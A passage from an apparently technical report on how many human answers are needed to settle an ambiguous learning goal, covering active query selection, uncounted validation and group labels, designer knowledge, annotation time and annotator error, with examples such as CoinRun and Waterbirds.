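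The sample of reward functions needed to calculate information gain is easy to draw when a reward has a handful of weights and hard when it is a network with thousands. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, trains the network on the first 8 answers and records how its parameters change. From this record it extracts 200 directions, collected in a matrix A, and writes the parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Az,

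where θ₀ is the network at the end of this initial training and z is now a list of 200 numbers. The learner then maintains a Gaussian distribution over z and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking an uncertain quantity. It can draw as many plausible networks from this distribution as it needs.

The simulated annotators gave the wrong answer about 5–15% of the time. Zhou and Biyik scored each method by the probability it assigned to the answers on 3,000 held-out queries, using the normalised area under the learning curve.

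| How the method represents uncertainty | Active minus random | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks (an ensemble) | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| A Gaussian around one trained network | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Samples of the last layer's parameters | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Random removal of parts of the network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

In this experiment, using a better model helped more than choosing queries. Choosing queries clearly helped the ensemble but had no reliable effect on PreferenceEKF. With chosen queries for both, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, so even with random queries it must have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen queries.

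The rule for choosing queries also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement between the sampled networks, or with uncertainty about the answer, PreferenceEKF did no better with chosen queries than with random ones. Agents trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods, despite the differences in the table.

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated answers with crowd-sourced human comparisons. No active version beat its random counterpart, and none of the methods predicted the answers well. They suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a model of a single annotator can't represent. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the experiment with one person's answers. Whatever the cause, a model that fits the answers badly will also give unreliable estimates of what the next answer will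 reveal.

The result is a reason not to rely on savings measured with simulated people, and little other evidence in robotics offsets it. The 12 participants in Merker and colleagues' preference study answered only actively chosen queries, so we can't tell from it how many answers random queries would have needed.

Chosen queries have beaten random ones on human labels elsewhere, though. Zhao and Jun tested their rule for choosing queries on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses. The learner kept a language model fixed, trained only a linear reward on top of it, and requested the recorded labels 50 at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, rewards trained with their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with random sampling or four other methods. They were also better at picking the best of eight new responses,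 as judged by two other reward models, although some confidence intervals for those gains included zero.

### Preference training of language models

Results are less favourable when the answers train the language model itself. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. In the online version, the model generates the pairs as it trains.

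One study compared random pairs with actively selected ones at the same labelling budget, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Other AI systems, from small reward models to GPT-5, supplied the labels. Active selection did not consistently improve how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

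Active selection did help in one case, when the smallest Gemma model was trained to be harmless. With random selection, the model's general abilities sometimes collapsed. Its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.55 points with one judge and 12.35 with another, with very large differences between runs. With active selection, the changes were +0.06 and −0.39. Active selection made training more stable, but it did not reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given level of performance.

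Oh and colleagues think random selection did well because pairs generated by the current model are already informative, which in this report's terms means the share of useful questions is high. If nine pairs in ten are useful, even perfect selection can save only about a tenth of the labels.

However, Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and it is an odd one for settling an ambiguous goal. It first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the response pairs among those with the largest difference in the model's own implied reward. Zhao and Jun's rule instead penalises a large estimated difference, because the learner may already be able to predict which response people prefer. The rule Oh and colleagues tested also has no set of candidate goals, so it can't look for questions on which such goals conflict. Their results are good evidence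 against using this kind of selection in ordinary preference training, but much weaker evidence about a learner that has specific candidate goals to distinguish.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) also reports that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models, and predicts the same for very noisy data. It found that the best training data depends on the model. Two models trained on the same three sets of preferences performed markedly differently across them, so queries chosen for one model may not suit another.

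### When choosing pays

Active querying helps most when disambiguating examples are rare. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) studies this case, with examples such as a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles, which could be sorting by colour or by shape until someone labels a blue square. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when queries targeted the examples with the least certain predictions. The gain came from selecting examples with unusual attributes, such as atypical backgrounds or rare product categories.

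Savings were smaller on ordinary image classification. With chosen queries, the pretrained models in *Plex* (2022) needed about 20–30% fewer labels to match the best accuracy they reached with random sampling. The tasks and methods differ, but one would expect this contrast if most labels are informative in ordinary classification and most are uninformative in an ambiguous task.

A learner can benefit from rare examples only if it recognises them. Tamkin and colleagues found that models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their queries, or did worse than with random ones. The attributes that separated the possible tasks were much easier to read from the pretrained models' internal features. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent seems to have lacked such a feature for the coin.

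Adding dimensions can either increase or reduce the benefit of choosing queries. In Zhao and Jun's example, more dimensions allow a larger saving because an even spread of questions wastes more of them. But that learner has the right features and a separate question for each. Park and Collins' learner had to extrapolate between the outcomes it had seen, and mutual-information querying failed as their number grew. Choosing by information gain is therefore safest with a few well-defined candidate goals, as in CoinRun once someone has identified "get the coin" and "go right". With many dimensions, the selection rule must also account for whether an answer will help with other questions.

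Good calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, should help for the same reason, but the evidence is mixed. PreferenceEKF was among the best-calibrated methods that Zhou and Biyik tested, yet it gained almost nothing from choosing its queries, perhaps because it learned so much from random ones that there was little left to gain. Dropout was less well calibrated and gained nothing either. A learner needs reliable uncertainty estimates to find good queries, but having them doesn't guarantee that the chosen queries will be much better than random ones.

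Occasional wrong answers don't necessarily remove the advantage. Suppose people answer correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority of three answers to disambiguating questions is right 97% of the time. A learner that chooses its questions needs three answers, while at m = 2% random labelling needs 150 on average to include three useful ones. Random labelling still needs 50 times as many answers, and the number saved by choosing has tripled. Park and Collins found that noise raised every count but increased the relative benefit of choosing.

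Both results assume that the learner has a roughly correct model of the errors. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two preference-learning algorithms with simulated teachers that had different faults. Each algorithm chose queries on which its own predictions disagreed. Both learned fairly efficiently from correct answers but often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong ones, for example by reversing 10% of its choices. On a difficult walking task, they did better when the teacher could call two similar behaviours equal, or skip a pair in which neither was good, than when it always picked the better one. Being able to call behaviours equal matters more for chosen queries than for random ones, because many selection rules favour close comparisons.

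Disagreement between people is harder to handle than random error. If half the annotators want the coin and half want the fastest route to the end of the level, asking more annotators will measure the split more precisely but won't settle which goal the designers meant.

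## Which inputs should count as supervision

DivDis used 16 labels to choose between two classifiers, and the ACE agent used one human choice in CoinRun. Both counts leave out the earlier work of setting up the learning algorithm, deciding how many candidates it should look for, and supplying data in which the goals conflict. Some methods also start from a network trained on other people's labels. Counting these inputs as supervision can change which method appears to need the least.

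### Labels used for tuning

Every learning method has settings that training does not determine, such as the weight DivDis puts on its penalty for dependent heads. Developers usually train several versions with different settings, test each on held-out labelled examples, and keep the best. These validation labels never enter the training loss, so it is easy to leave them out of the main label count.

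Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, found that uncounted validation labels could outnumber the training labels that were counted. They studied methods that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Many researchers tested such methods on SVHN, a set of images of digits, with 1,000 training labels, but tuned them on about 7,000 validation labels. The methods therefore used about 8,000 labels, and anyone who had that many would train on most of them.

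A smaller validation set gives a noisier measurement. To be 95% confident that a measured error rate is within p of the true one, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2p²)

labels. For p = 1 percentage point, that is about 18,400, and the methods Oliver and colleagues compared often differed by a point or less. When they cut the validation set to a tenth of the size of the training set, they could not tell the methods apart.

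Later work partly revised this pessimistic conclusion. *DMT* (2020) tuned on 200 validation images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where most earlier papers had used 5,000. To learn more from each image, it scored the probability a model gave to the correct class instead of only whether the model was right. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that tuning with a limited labelling budget improved test performance on four datasets. A small validation set can therefore help tune one method even if it is too small to rank two similar ones.

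Settling a goal takes fewer labels than ranking similar methods, because the candidates give very different answers on disambiguating examples. For p = 25 points, the same formula gives only 30 labels. Tuning can therefore settle the goal by itself, which is the main reason to count the labels it uses as supervision.

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested algorithms on kinds of image that were absent from training. One of their datasets is Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour helps to predict its label, but the relationship changes between training and test. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to ignore such unstable features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 versions of each algorithm with different settings and selected one version by each of three methods.

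| Where the validation labels came from | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of data as in training | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One kind of training data held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test data | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's accuracy rose by 18 points when researchers used labels from the test data to choose the version, and without those labels it had almost no advantage over ordinary training. Choosing one of 20 versions can pass at most log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits of information to the final model, and choosing between two candidate goals takes only one bit. If developers also chose among 100 saved checkpoints from each run, they would have 2,000 versions and could pass on 11 bits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not allow this and limited each algorithm to 20 measurements on the test data. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that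 researchers should say when they have used test data to choose.

Validation labels help settle a goal only if some of the examples distinguish between the possible goals. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the trouble with model selection to validation sets that share the training set's misleading correlation. In CoinRun, for example, a validation set with the coin always at the right-hand end would give "get the coin" and "go right" the same score, no matter how many levels it had.

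The best argument against counting tuning as supervision is that developers may do it once and reuse the settings on many tasks. This doesn't always work, because the best settings can vary widely between tasks. Across six datasets, the best weight that Daniels and colleagues found for the disagreement penalty in DivDis ranged from 1 to 64. But they found these weights without labels for the new data, using the loss on that data and on held-out labelled training data, so this kind of tuning takes computing time but no further human answers.

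### Labels that identify the proxy

The validation labels that most influence an ambiguous goal are often *group labels*. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines a group label as an example's class paired with whether a misleading feature is present. Waterbirds has four groups because each of its two kinds of bird appears on each of two backgrounds. All but one of the correction methods compared in the study require group labels.

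A classifier that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group it handles worst) is low even if such pictures are too rare to affect its average much. To calculate worst-group accuracy, someone has to judge both the bird and the background in each image, and has to know that the background is the feature to check. By then, they have already told the developers that "classify the background" is the wrong goal, and the developers use that information when they choose the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

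Lee and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing DivDis with earlier methods, including Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains a classifier, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It needs no group labels for training, but developers normally use them to tune it. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two ways of tuning.

| Dataset and method | Tuned on worst-group accuracy | Tuned on average accuracy |
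|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| CelebA, DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% |

JTT outperforms DivDis on both datasets when group labels are available for tuning, but DivDis does better without them. Two other earlier methods lost between 14 and 53 points without group labels. On CelebA, DivDis is robust to the choice of tuning measure, but it scores poorly with either one. A developer who could obtain group labels would do much better with JTT.

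The right-hand column also involves supervision, because average accuracy requires labelled images from the new setting and DivDis uses its 16 labels as well. Lee and colleagues point out that these 16 labels give DivDis no unfair advantage, since earlier methods also used labels from the new setting for tuning. This is a good reason to count the tuning labels for every method. Otherwise, a method that reports its 16 labels can appear to need more supervision than one that relies on a large validation set.

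DivDis may not have needed any labels from the new setting for tuning. Lee and colleagues trained it on Waterbirds with 25 combinations of hyperparameters. The combination with the best average accuracy on held-out images like those in training had a worst-group accuracy of 84.7%, less than a percentage point below the best of the 25. But the labelled images in ordinary Waterbirds include some birds on the "wrong" background. If every bird matched its background, held-out images could still expose hyperparameters that damage training, but they could not show which candidate goal was intended.

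Group labels also take a lot of work to collect when one group is rare. By the formula above, measuring accuracy on a single group to within 10 points takes 185 labelled examples from that group. If the group makes up 2% of the images, a person labelling randomly chosen images would have to judge about 9,250 to find that many. Passive supervision is labour-intensive for the same reason.

Recent studies are more open about this, but many still depend on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists which methods use them at each stage, then selects every method's best checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. This treats the methods equally but does not measure how any of them would perform if nobody had identified the proxy. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*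 (2025) calls it more realistic to assume that no group labels are available for training, selection or tuning.

Validation data is also sometimes used for training. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains on a small, balanced validation set with group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses half of the validation set to correct a trained model, and reports that a larger and more diverse portion improves the result. Both methods train the model on these labels, so a count of training labels that leaves them out is too low.

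In an experiment by Daniels and colleagues, the benefit of adding labels for the proxy varied by method and by what was measured. On ordinary Waterbirds, they first trained both heads on bird labels, then repeated the training with bird labels for one head and background labels for the other. With the extra labels, DivDis improved from 72.9% to 92.4% at classifying backgrounds, while its worst-group accuracy on birds hardly changed. ACE with a bound of 50% improved on both, though its gain on birds, from 70.9% to 75.6%, was small compared with the variation between runs. D-BAT gained most, with average accuracy on birds rising from 60.2% to 89.6%. A label should still count as supervision if it turns out to make little difference, because the person had to supply it before anyone could know whether it would help.

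Sometimes a program can supply the group labels. *UNMASK* (2026) builds balanced groups of text examples from logical rules that describe the misleading features, without human annotation. In CoinRun, the game's code could likewise record whether the coin is at the end of the level. Researchers then need to count only the judgements people made when writing or checking the rules, not one per example.

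### What the designers already knew

Designers can also provide information about the goal without labelling anything. Readers of the HappyFaces post discussed whether this should be allowed. One wanted to run a competition on the dataset and asked how to stop contestants from cropping the images to show one classifier only the face and the other only the text. Another replied that using such knowledge would be cheating on a benchmark meant to test general capabilities. But he would want a safety system bought from a company to contain a lot of domain knowledge, which he considered a normal part of safety engineering. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers with domain knowledge, and said it intended its method to help them detect and correct unexpected changes in deployment.

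Both judgements are reasonable because buying a system and benchmarking a method serve different purposes. A buyer wants the system to work, and including knowledge the engineers already have may take almost no effort. A benchmark estimates how well a method would handle an ambiguity nobody anticipated. A contestant who crops the images has used knowledge of how to resolve the ambiguity, even without using any labels.

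Cropping is an obvious case, but setting the number of heads to two also uses knowledge of the problem, because it assumes there is one proxy worth finding. One could instead train more heads to find out how many goals there are, but *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found no meaningful improvement from this. With the second-best network tested, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions. Its performance fell with as many as 64 heads.

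Knowledge of the unlabelled data can matter more. In the same study, the accuracy of DivDis and D-BAT fell by up to 30 points when the disambiguating share moved away from the value that suited each method, and adjusting the number of heads or the weight on disagreement did not recover the loss. A designer who collects data with the right share has therefore contributed a good deal. This contribution is easy to count if people inspect each example to get the share right. Checking 1,000 X-rays for a chest drain to balance the set, for instance, would take 1,000 human judgements about the proxy, even though the training algorithm would treat the X-rays as unlabelled.

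The choice of network also greatly narrows the candidates. With two classes, 1,000 unlabelled images can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and a sufficiently flexible network could produce any of them while still fitting its training data. Telling them all apart would take at least 1,000 yes/no answers. DivDis needs far fewer because its network is much more likely to produce some labellings than others. Disagreement between classifiers would not be enough on its own. *Unraveling the Key Components* proves that for 1,000 images there are 1,999 classifiers such that any two agree on at most half of the images and none is right on more than half.

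The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, researchers kept the labelled images fixed and trained D-BAT with two networks, a plain one and ResNet18, a standard image network. With one set of unlabelled images, the plain network reached 89.2% and ResNet18 reached 56.7%, where guessing would score 50%. With another set, the plain network fell to 55.4% and ResNet18 rose to 77.0%. The researchers built the two sets to produce this reversal, so ordinary data may have a smaller effect. But a designer who can't tell which case applies would need labels from the new setting to choose a network.

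Designer knowledge has no natural unit. Every method reflects thousands of choices, and it would be arbitrary to count "use two heads" as one label or ten. This is a good reason not to add such choices to the total, but researchers can still report what they assumed and measure how performance changes when the assumption is wrong, as *Unraveling the Key Components* does.

### Pretraining as earlier supervision

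A pretrained network may need few labels for a new task because people have already supplied many for another. Oliver and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, using 4,000 of its labels. A network trained only on those labels had an error rate of 20.26%. The best method that also used unlabelled images reduced this to 13.13%. When they instead pretrained the network on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs labelled by people, and then trained it on the 4,000 labels, the error rate was 12.09%.

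Because 252 ImageNet classes resembled CIFAR-10 classes, Oliver and colleagues removed them and repeated the experiment. The error rose only to 12.91%, so about nine-tenths of the improvement over the plain network remained. Most of the benefit therefore came from general features, not from labels for nearly the same categories. Pretraining did not convincingly help with recognising the digits in SVHN, so the earlier labels had to be at least somewhat relevant to the new task.

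These results compare error at a fixed number of labels, so they don't measure how many labels pretraining saved. The five-fold saving that Tamkin and colleagues found is closer to what we want, because only pretrained models achieved it. Besides helping a network recognise disambiguating examples, pretraining could make it favour the intended goal from the start. ImageNet's labels name objects, including many birds, so they might lead a network to classify a Waterbirds picture by the bird rather than the lake. But such a preference is not reliable. *Unraveling the Key Components* found gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best and second-best combinations of architecture and pretraining, and the model that did best on ImageNet did poorly in all the tests.

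There are good reasons not to count ImageNet's million labels against every method that uses them. People supplied them once, thousands of projects have reused them, and the next project doesn't need anyone to label the images again. If all the methods in a comparison start from the same network, the earlier labels also can't explain the differences between them. Some pretraining uses no labels at all. But if one method starts from a better network than another, a reader may wrongly attribute its need for fewer labels to how it queries people.

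When a language model answers questions in a person's place, a study should report its answers separately from human ones. In Merker and colleagues' preference experiments, the robot asked people at most ten questions per task, but GPT-5.2 had first judged which of eight features mattered. If a person had made those judgements, the maximum would have been 18. The language model's answers took no human time, but they supplied information about human preferences that it had learned from people. The language model may also judge badly on an unusual task, and separate reporting tells anyone applying the method to such a task that a person might have to take over.

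### Looking without labelling

People can also choose a goal by inspecting a model. For example, they could tell from the regions Grad-CAM highlighted which DivDis head relied on the photograph and which on the digit. Lee and colleagues consider it an advantage that this method needs only unlabelled images from the new setting.

This helps when labels from the new setting are hard to get, but the judgement is still human input. The person's choice between two classifiers conveys one bit, as would a perfect answer about a disambiguating example. Choosing the other classifier would have produced a different final model. Lee and colleagues also suggest automating the check by comparing the highlighted region with existing outlines of objects in pictures, such as those in ImageNet and COCO. The people who drew the outlines would then have supplied the judgement earlier.

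The ACE agent in CoinRun shows how easily the same human judgement can be counted or left out. Armstrong and colleagues counted a person's choice between two high-reward images as one human answer. Suppose the developers had instead looked through high-reward images while debugging, noticed that one reward favoured coins, and kept that reward. They would have made the same judgement, but the paper could have reported that the agent needed no feedback.

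Inspection should count as supervision when it affects the agent's goal. A developer who watches ten agents and discards the nine that run past the coin has made ten judgements about the goal. Watching a recording of the final agent to make a figure is not supervision. Developers look at their systems too often to record every instance, but most of these looks don't affect the goal and can be left out of the count.

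### What to report

A workable rule is to report every human judgement that could have changed the final model if the person had judged differently. Validation labels count even when they only confirm the settings the developers started with, because the developers needed those labels to find that out. Labels used only to measure the finished model do not count, unless the developers change something after seeing the score.

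Applied literally, the rule would also count ImageNet's million labels and every decision the designers made. The resulting total would obscure the differences researchers want to measure, so the inputs need separate entries.

| Input | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training labels, demonstrations and answers to queries | The number of each |
| Validation labels | The number, with each attribute judged counted separately |
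| Inspection of models, agents or high-reward images | The number of judgements used to keep, reject or change a version |
| Designer knowledge | What the designers assumed about the goals and data, and how performance changes if they are wrong |
| Pretraining and AI judges | The model, any known human labels behind it, and whether every method used the same one |

Under this rule, the SVHN experiments would report about 8,000 labels instead of 1,000. The ACE agent's entry for CoinRun would still begin with one answer, but it would also state that the designers supplied 50 levels with the coin moved, had the agent explore them mainly by moving right, and looked for exactly two rewards. The entry would also count any images the developers inspected before settling on that procedure, if those images could have led them to change it.

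## What one answer costs and how reliable it is

Even when a study lists labels, comparisons and demonstrations separately, a designer has to decide which to ask for. That depends on how long people take to give each one and how reliable their answers are.

### How long people take

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, timed two kinds of feedback in Car Racing, a game in which a car has to follow a winding track. A person either labelled single moments of play as good, neutral or unsafe, or watched two short clips and picked the better one. A label took 1.66 seconds on average and a comparison 7.09, so 500 comparisons took about as long as 2,205 labels, roughly an hour. After 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on comparisons drove considerably better than agents trained on labels.

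Labels were quick partly because each clip supplied 49 of them. Each label needed little fresh attention, and neighbouring labels were mostly the same. Comparisons were slower here, though people may still find them easier than absolute scores. Researchers often prefer comparisons on that assumption, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* notes.

Both totals also leave out the 600 drives that Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded to build the simulator that produced the clips. If each drive lasted half a minute, like the later drives inside the simulator, recording them took another five hours of a person's time.

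The time a judgment takes depends more on what people have to look at than on the format of the question. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took 56 to 57 seconds on average to judge an item for harmlessness or helpfulness. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. A comparison can take from seven seconds to seven minutes, which costs 3 cents to $1.75 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour.

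When a comparison is already slow, asking for more detail can add little time. The annotators who compared long responses needed only 36 seconds more to mark the passages they liked and disliked, and each item then gave an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. But all these pairs come from one person's reading, so a misunderstanding would affect all of them. Explanations can add much more time. The evaluators for *PERSONAJUDGE* spent about five times as long talking through their reasoning as on the judgement itself.

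### Information per minute

A question with more possible answers can yield more information, but people take longer to answer it. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured both effects on a task where a learner classifies words as positive or negative. A person can label one word, pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

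For a list of four, the second question has 8 possible answers, so each answer gives at most 3 bits. The third has 120 possible answers (4! orderings times 5 places for the mark), so each gives at most 6.9 bits. The last column below is the number of queries times the time each one takes.

| Query | Time each | Most it can convey | Most per minute | Queries to 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
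| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1 bit | 14 bits | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 s | 3 bits | 28 bits | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 s | 6.9 bits | 24 bits | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking words needs 85% fewer queries than labelling but takes only 42% less time, and it is no faster than picking one word. The times come from models fitted to the responses of 83 people who picked words and 63 who ranked them. The query counts come from simulated annotators, whose answers Martín-Urcelay and colleagues drew from crowdsourced word scores, so the totals assume that people would answer as well as the simulated annotators did.

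The best question also depends on the length of the list. Picking from ten words taught the learner more per query than picking from three, but less per minute. Ranking ten words had the highest estimated rate of information on the interface tested. With different assumed response times, picking one of two words was best, so a designer can't assume the same query type will be best on a new interface without timing people on it.

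When only two candidate goals remain, the learner is missing one bit, so a ranking that can carry up to 6.9 bits still provides at most one bit about the goal. A single well-chosen label would be a better use of the person's time. Longer answers become worthwhile when there are many candidates to separate.

One fair way to compare formats is to give people equal time with each. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes comparing behaviours in pairs and 21 minutes comparing them in groups. The paper also counted their mistakes, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

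Fast answers don't guarantee a short session, either. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people looking for robot behaviours to use as signals took 27 seconds over each query, but only 9 seconds over each behaviour when they browsed freely. Browsing still took longer in total, 654 seconds compared with 415, because they tried 73 behaviours on average and answered only 15 queries.

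### When a demonstration says more than a comparison

A demonstration contains many choices. Each time a player in CoinRun turns back for a coin instead of running on, the learner gets evidence against "go right". Suppose five successive moves are each nine times as likely if the goal is "get the coin" as if it is "go right". If the learner treats the moves as independent, together they shift the odds by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, while a single comparison that is right 90% of the time shifts them by a factor of 9. A demonstration also doesn't require the learner to think of the right alternatives to show.

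Demonstrations can also be unreliable, because people often can't perform the behaviour well. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan (2019) points out that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics, while preferences are an inefficient way to learn a complicated reward because each one is a choice between two options. Palan proposes DemPref, which uses demonstrations to narrow down the possible rewards and then uses preference queries to learn about those that remain. In numerical experiments, DemPref was significantly more efficient than active preference learning alone.

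*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, under its model of the demonstrator, collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as asking questions first. The person would give the same demonstrations either way, but the robot can use them to choose better questions, and it can still ask any question it could have asked at the start.

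The proof assumes that the robot interprets the demonstrations correctly. When the robot misinterprets them, as in Merker and colleagues' coffee example, it has to use its first questions to correct a false belief.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot decide when it has seen enough. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and the Bayesian version keeps a probability for every possible reward. After each demonstration, the robot does the following:

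1. Find the most probable reward and the policy that is best for it.
2. Draw many other rewards from the current probabilities.
3. For each one, calculate how much the policy would lose if that reward were the true one.
4. Find a loss that at least 95% of the draws stay below, with a margin for sampling error.
5. Stop if this loss is below a threshold set by the user. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

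They measure the loss as

(V* − V_robot) / (V* − V_random),

where V* is the value of the best policy under the sampled reward, V_robot is the value of the robot's policy and V_random is the value of acting at random. A loss of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and a loss of 1 means it is no better than random.

In a grid of 25 squares with four kinds of terrain, the bound fell close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Older mathematical guarantees would have required about 1.6 million demonstrations to bring the loss below 0.1 on comparable grids. Each demonstration showed only the right move in one square, so we shouldn't expect the same count for full play-throughs of CoinRun. When the robot also chose where to request the next demonstration, it needed about 13% fewer squares.

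Eleven people then taught the robot in a grid and in a simple driving game. It stopped after seeing moves in 22% of the situations in the grid and 25% in the driving game. Two simpler stopping rules needed 45% to 69%. One of them waits until the policy stops changing, which can also happen because the last few demonstrations all showed the same thing. Participants rated the policies from the new method slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

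The method bounds the loss only in the environment where the robot calculates it. Suppose the robot has seen demonstrations only on ordinary CoinRun levels, and "get the coin" and "go right" remain equally probable. On those levels, its policy is nearly optimal under either goal, so the bound is close to zero and the robot stops asking. If it instead calculates the loss on levels where the coin has been moved, the bound stays high until one goal's probability falls below 5%. The method can therefore detect the ambiguity only if someone provides levels where the two goals require different behavior.

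### How many answers make up for mistakes

Suppose two candidate goals are equally likely and predict different answers to every question. If each answer is right with probability p and errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the goal it supports by p/(1 − p). If answers are 90% reliable, that factor is 9, so a goal needs a lead of three answers to pass 99% probability, which puts the odds at 729 to 1.

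Each answer moves the lead towards the right goal by 2p − 1 on average, or 0.8 here, so reaching a lead of three takes about 3/0.8 = 3.75 answers. The exact average is 3.74, because about one run in 730 ends too soon, with the wrong goal ahead. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability. Its last column assumes that people label random examples, 2% of which distinguish between the goals.

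| Answers that are right | Each answer multiplies the odds by | Lead needed for 99% | Average number of answers | Average number of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 3.7 | 187 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 6.6 | 331 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 6 | 14.8 | 741 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 23 | 225 | about 11,300 |

Answers that are right 70% of the time are worth collecting only if they take about a quarter as long as answers that are right 90% of the time. If watching a clip twice raises annotators' accuracy from 70% to 90%, the second viewing is worth the extra time.

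The learner can also get evidence about reliability without taking more of the annotator's time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses how long people take to answer alongside the answer itself, since a slow choice may mean that the two options were close. The interface logs for *PERSONAJUDGE* likewise took no extra annotator time.

### Chosen questions can be harder

Reliability depends on the question as well as the person, so a learner that chooses its own questions can get less reliable answers. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities in half. But if the person's reward rises by 1 for every extra metre per second, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose the faster speed only 55%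 of the time (last row of the table).

This happens with a popular rule called volume removal, which picks questions to rule out as many possible rewards as it can. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing two identical trajectories is an optimal question under this rule, although the answer reveals nothing. Information gain avoids the problem because it favours questions that the person can answer confidently. In simulations, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal, and people found its questions easier, on screen and with a real robot.

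That study compares two ways of choosing questions, so it doesn't show whether chosen questions are harder than random ones, though this is a common concern. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) observes that questions optimised for a robot's learning often mislead or confuse people. One way to make such questions easier is to tell users what to attend to, as Merker and colleagues' explanations did.

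A learner is less likely to ask difficult questions when it is deciding between two distinct candidate goals than when it is estimating exact weights. For example, a clip in which the agent collects the coin is easy to tell apart from one in which it runs past.

Bıyık and colleagues also let the robot account for the effort of answering. They subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. The penalty can reflect how long the answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. But it has to be in the same units as information, which can end the questioning too early. With two goals and 90% reliability, the information gain falls from 0.53 bits for the first question to 0.03 after two answers that agree, yet a third matching answer takes the robot past 99% confidence. With a penalty of 0.1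 bits, the robot would never reach 99%, even if pursuing the wrong goal would be a disaster.

### Mistakes that repetition doesn't remove

The calculation above fails when errors are not independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an annotator has misunderstood the task, in which case all their answers are wrong. Otherwise, all their answers are right. The first answer gives 90% confidence in one goal. The next hundred will all agree with it, but confidence should stay at 90%. A learner that assumes independent errors will reach 99.9% confidence after three answers.

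Asking three people instead of asking one person three times helps if their misunderstandings are independent, but not if they have a common cause, such as an ambiguous instruction or a video in which the coin is too small to see.

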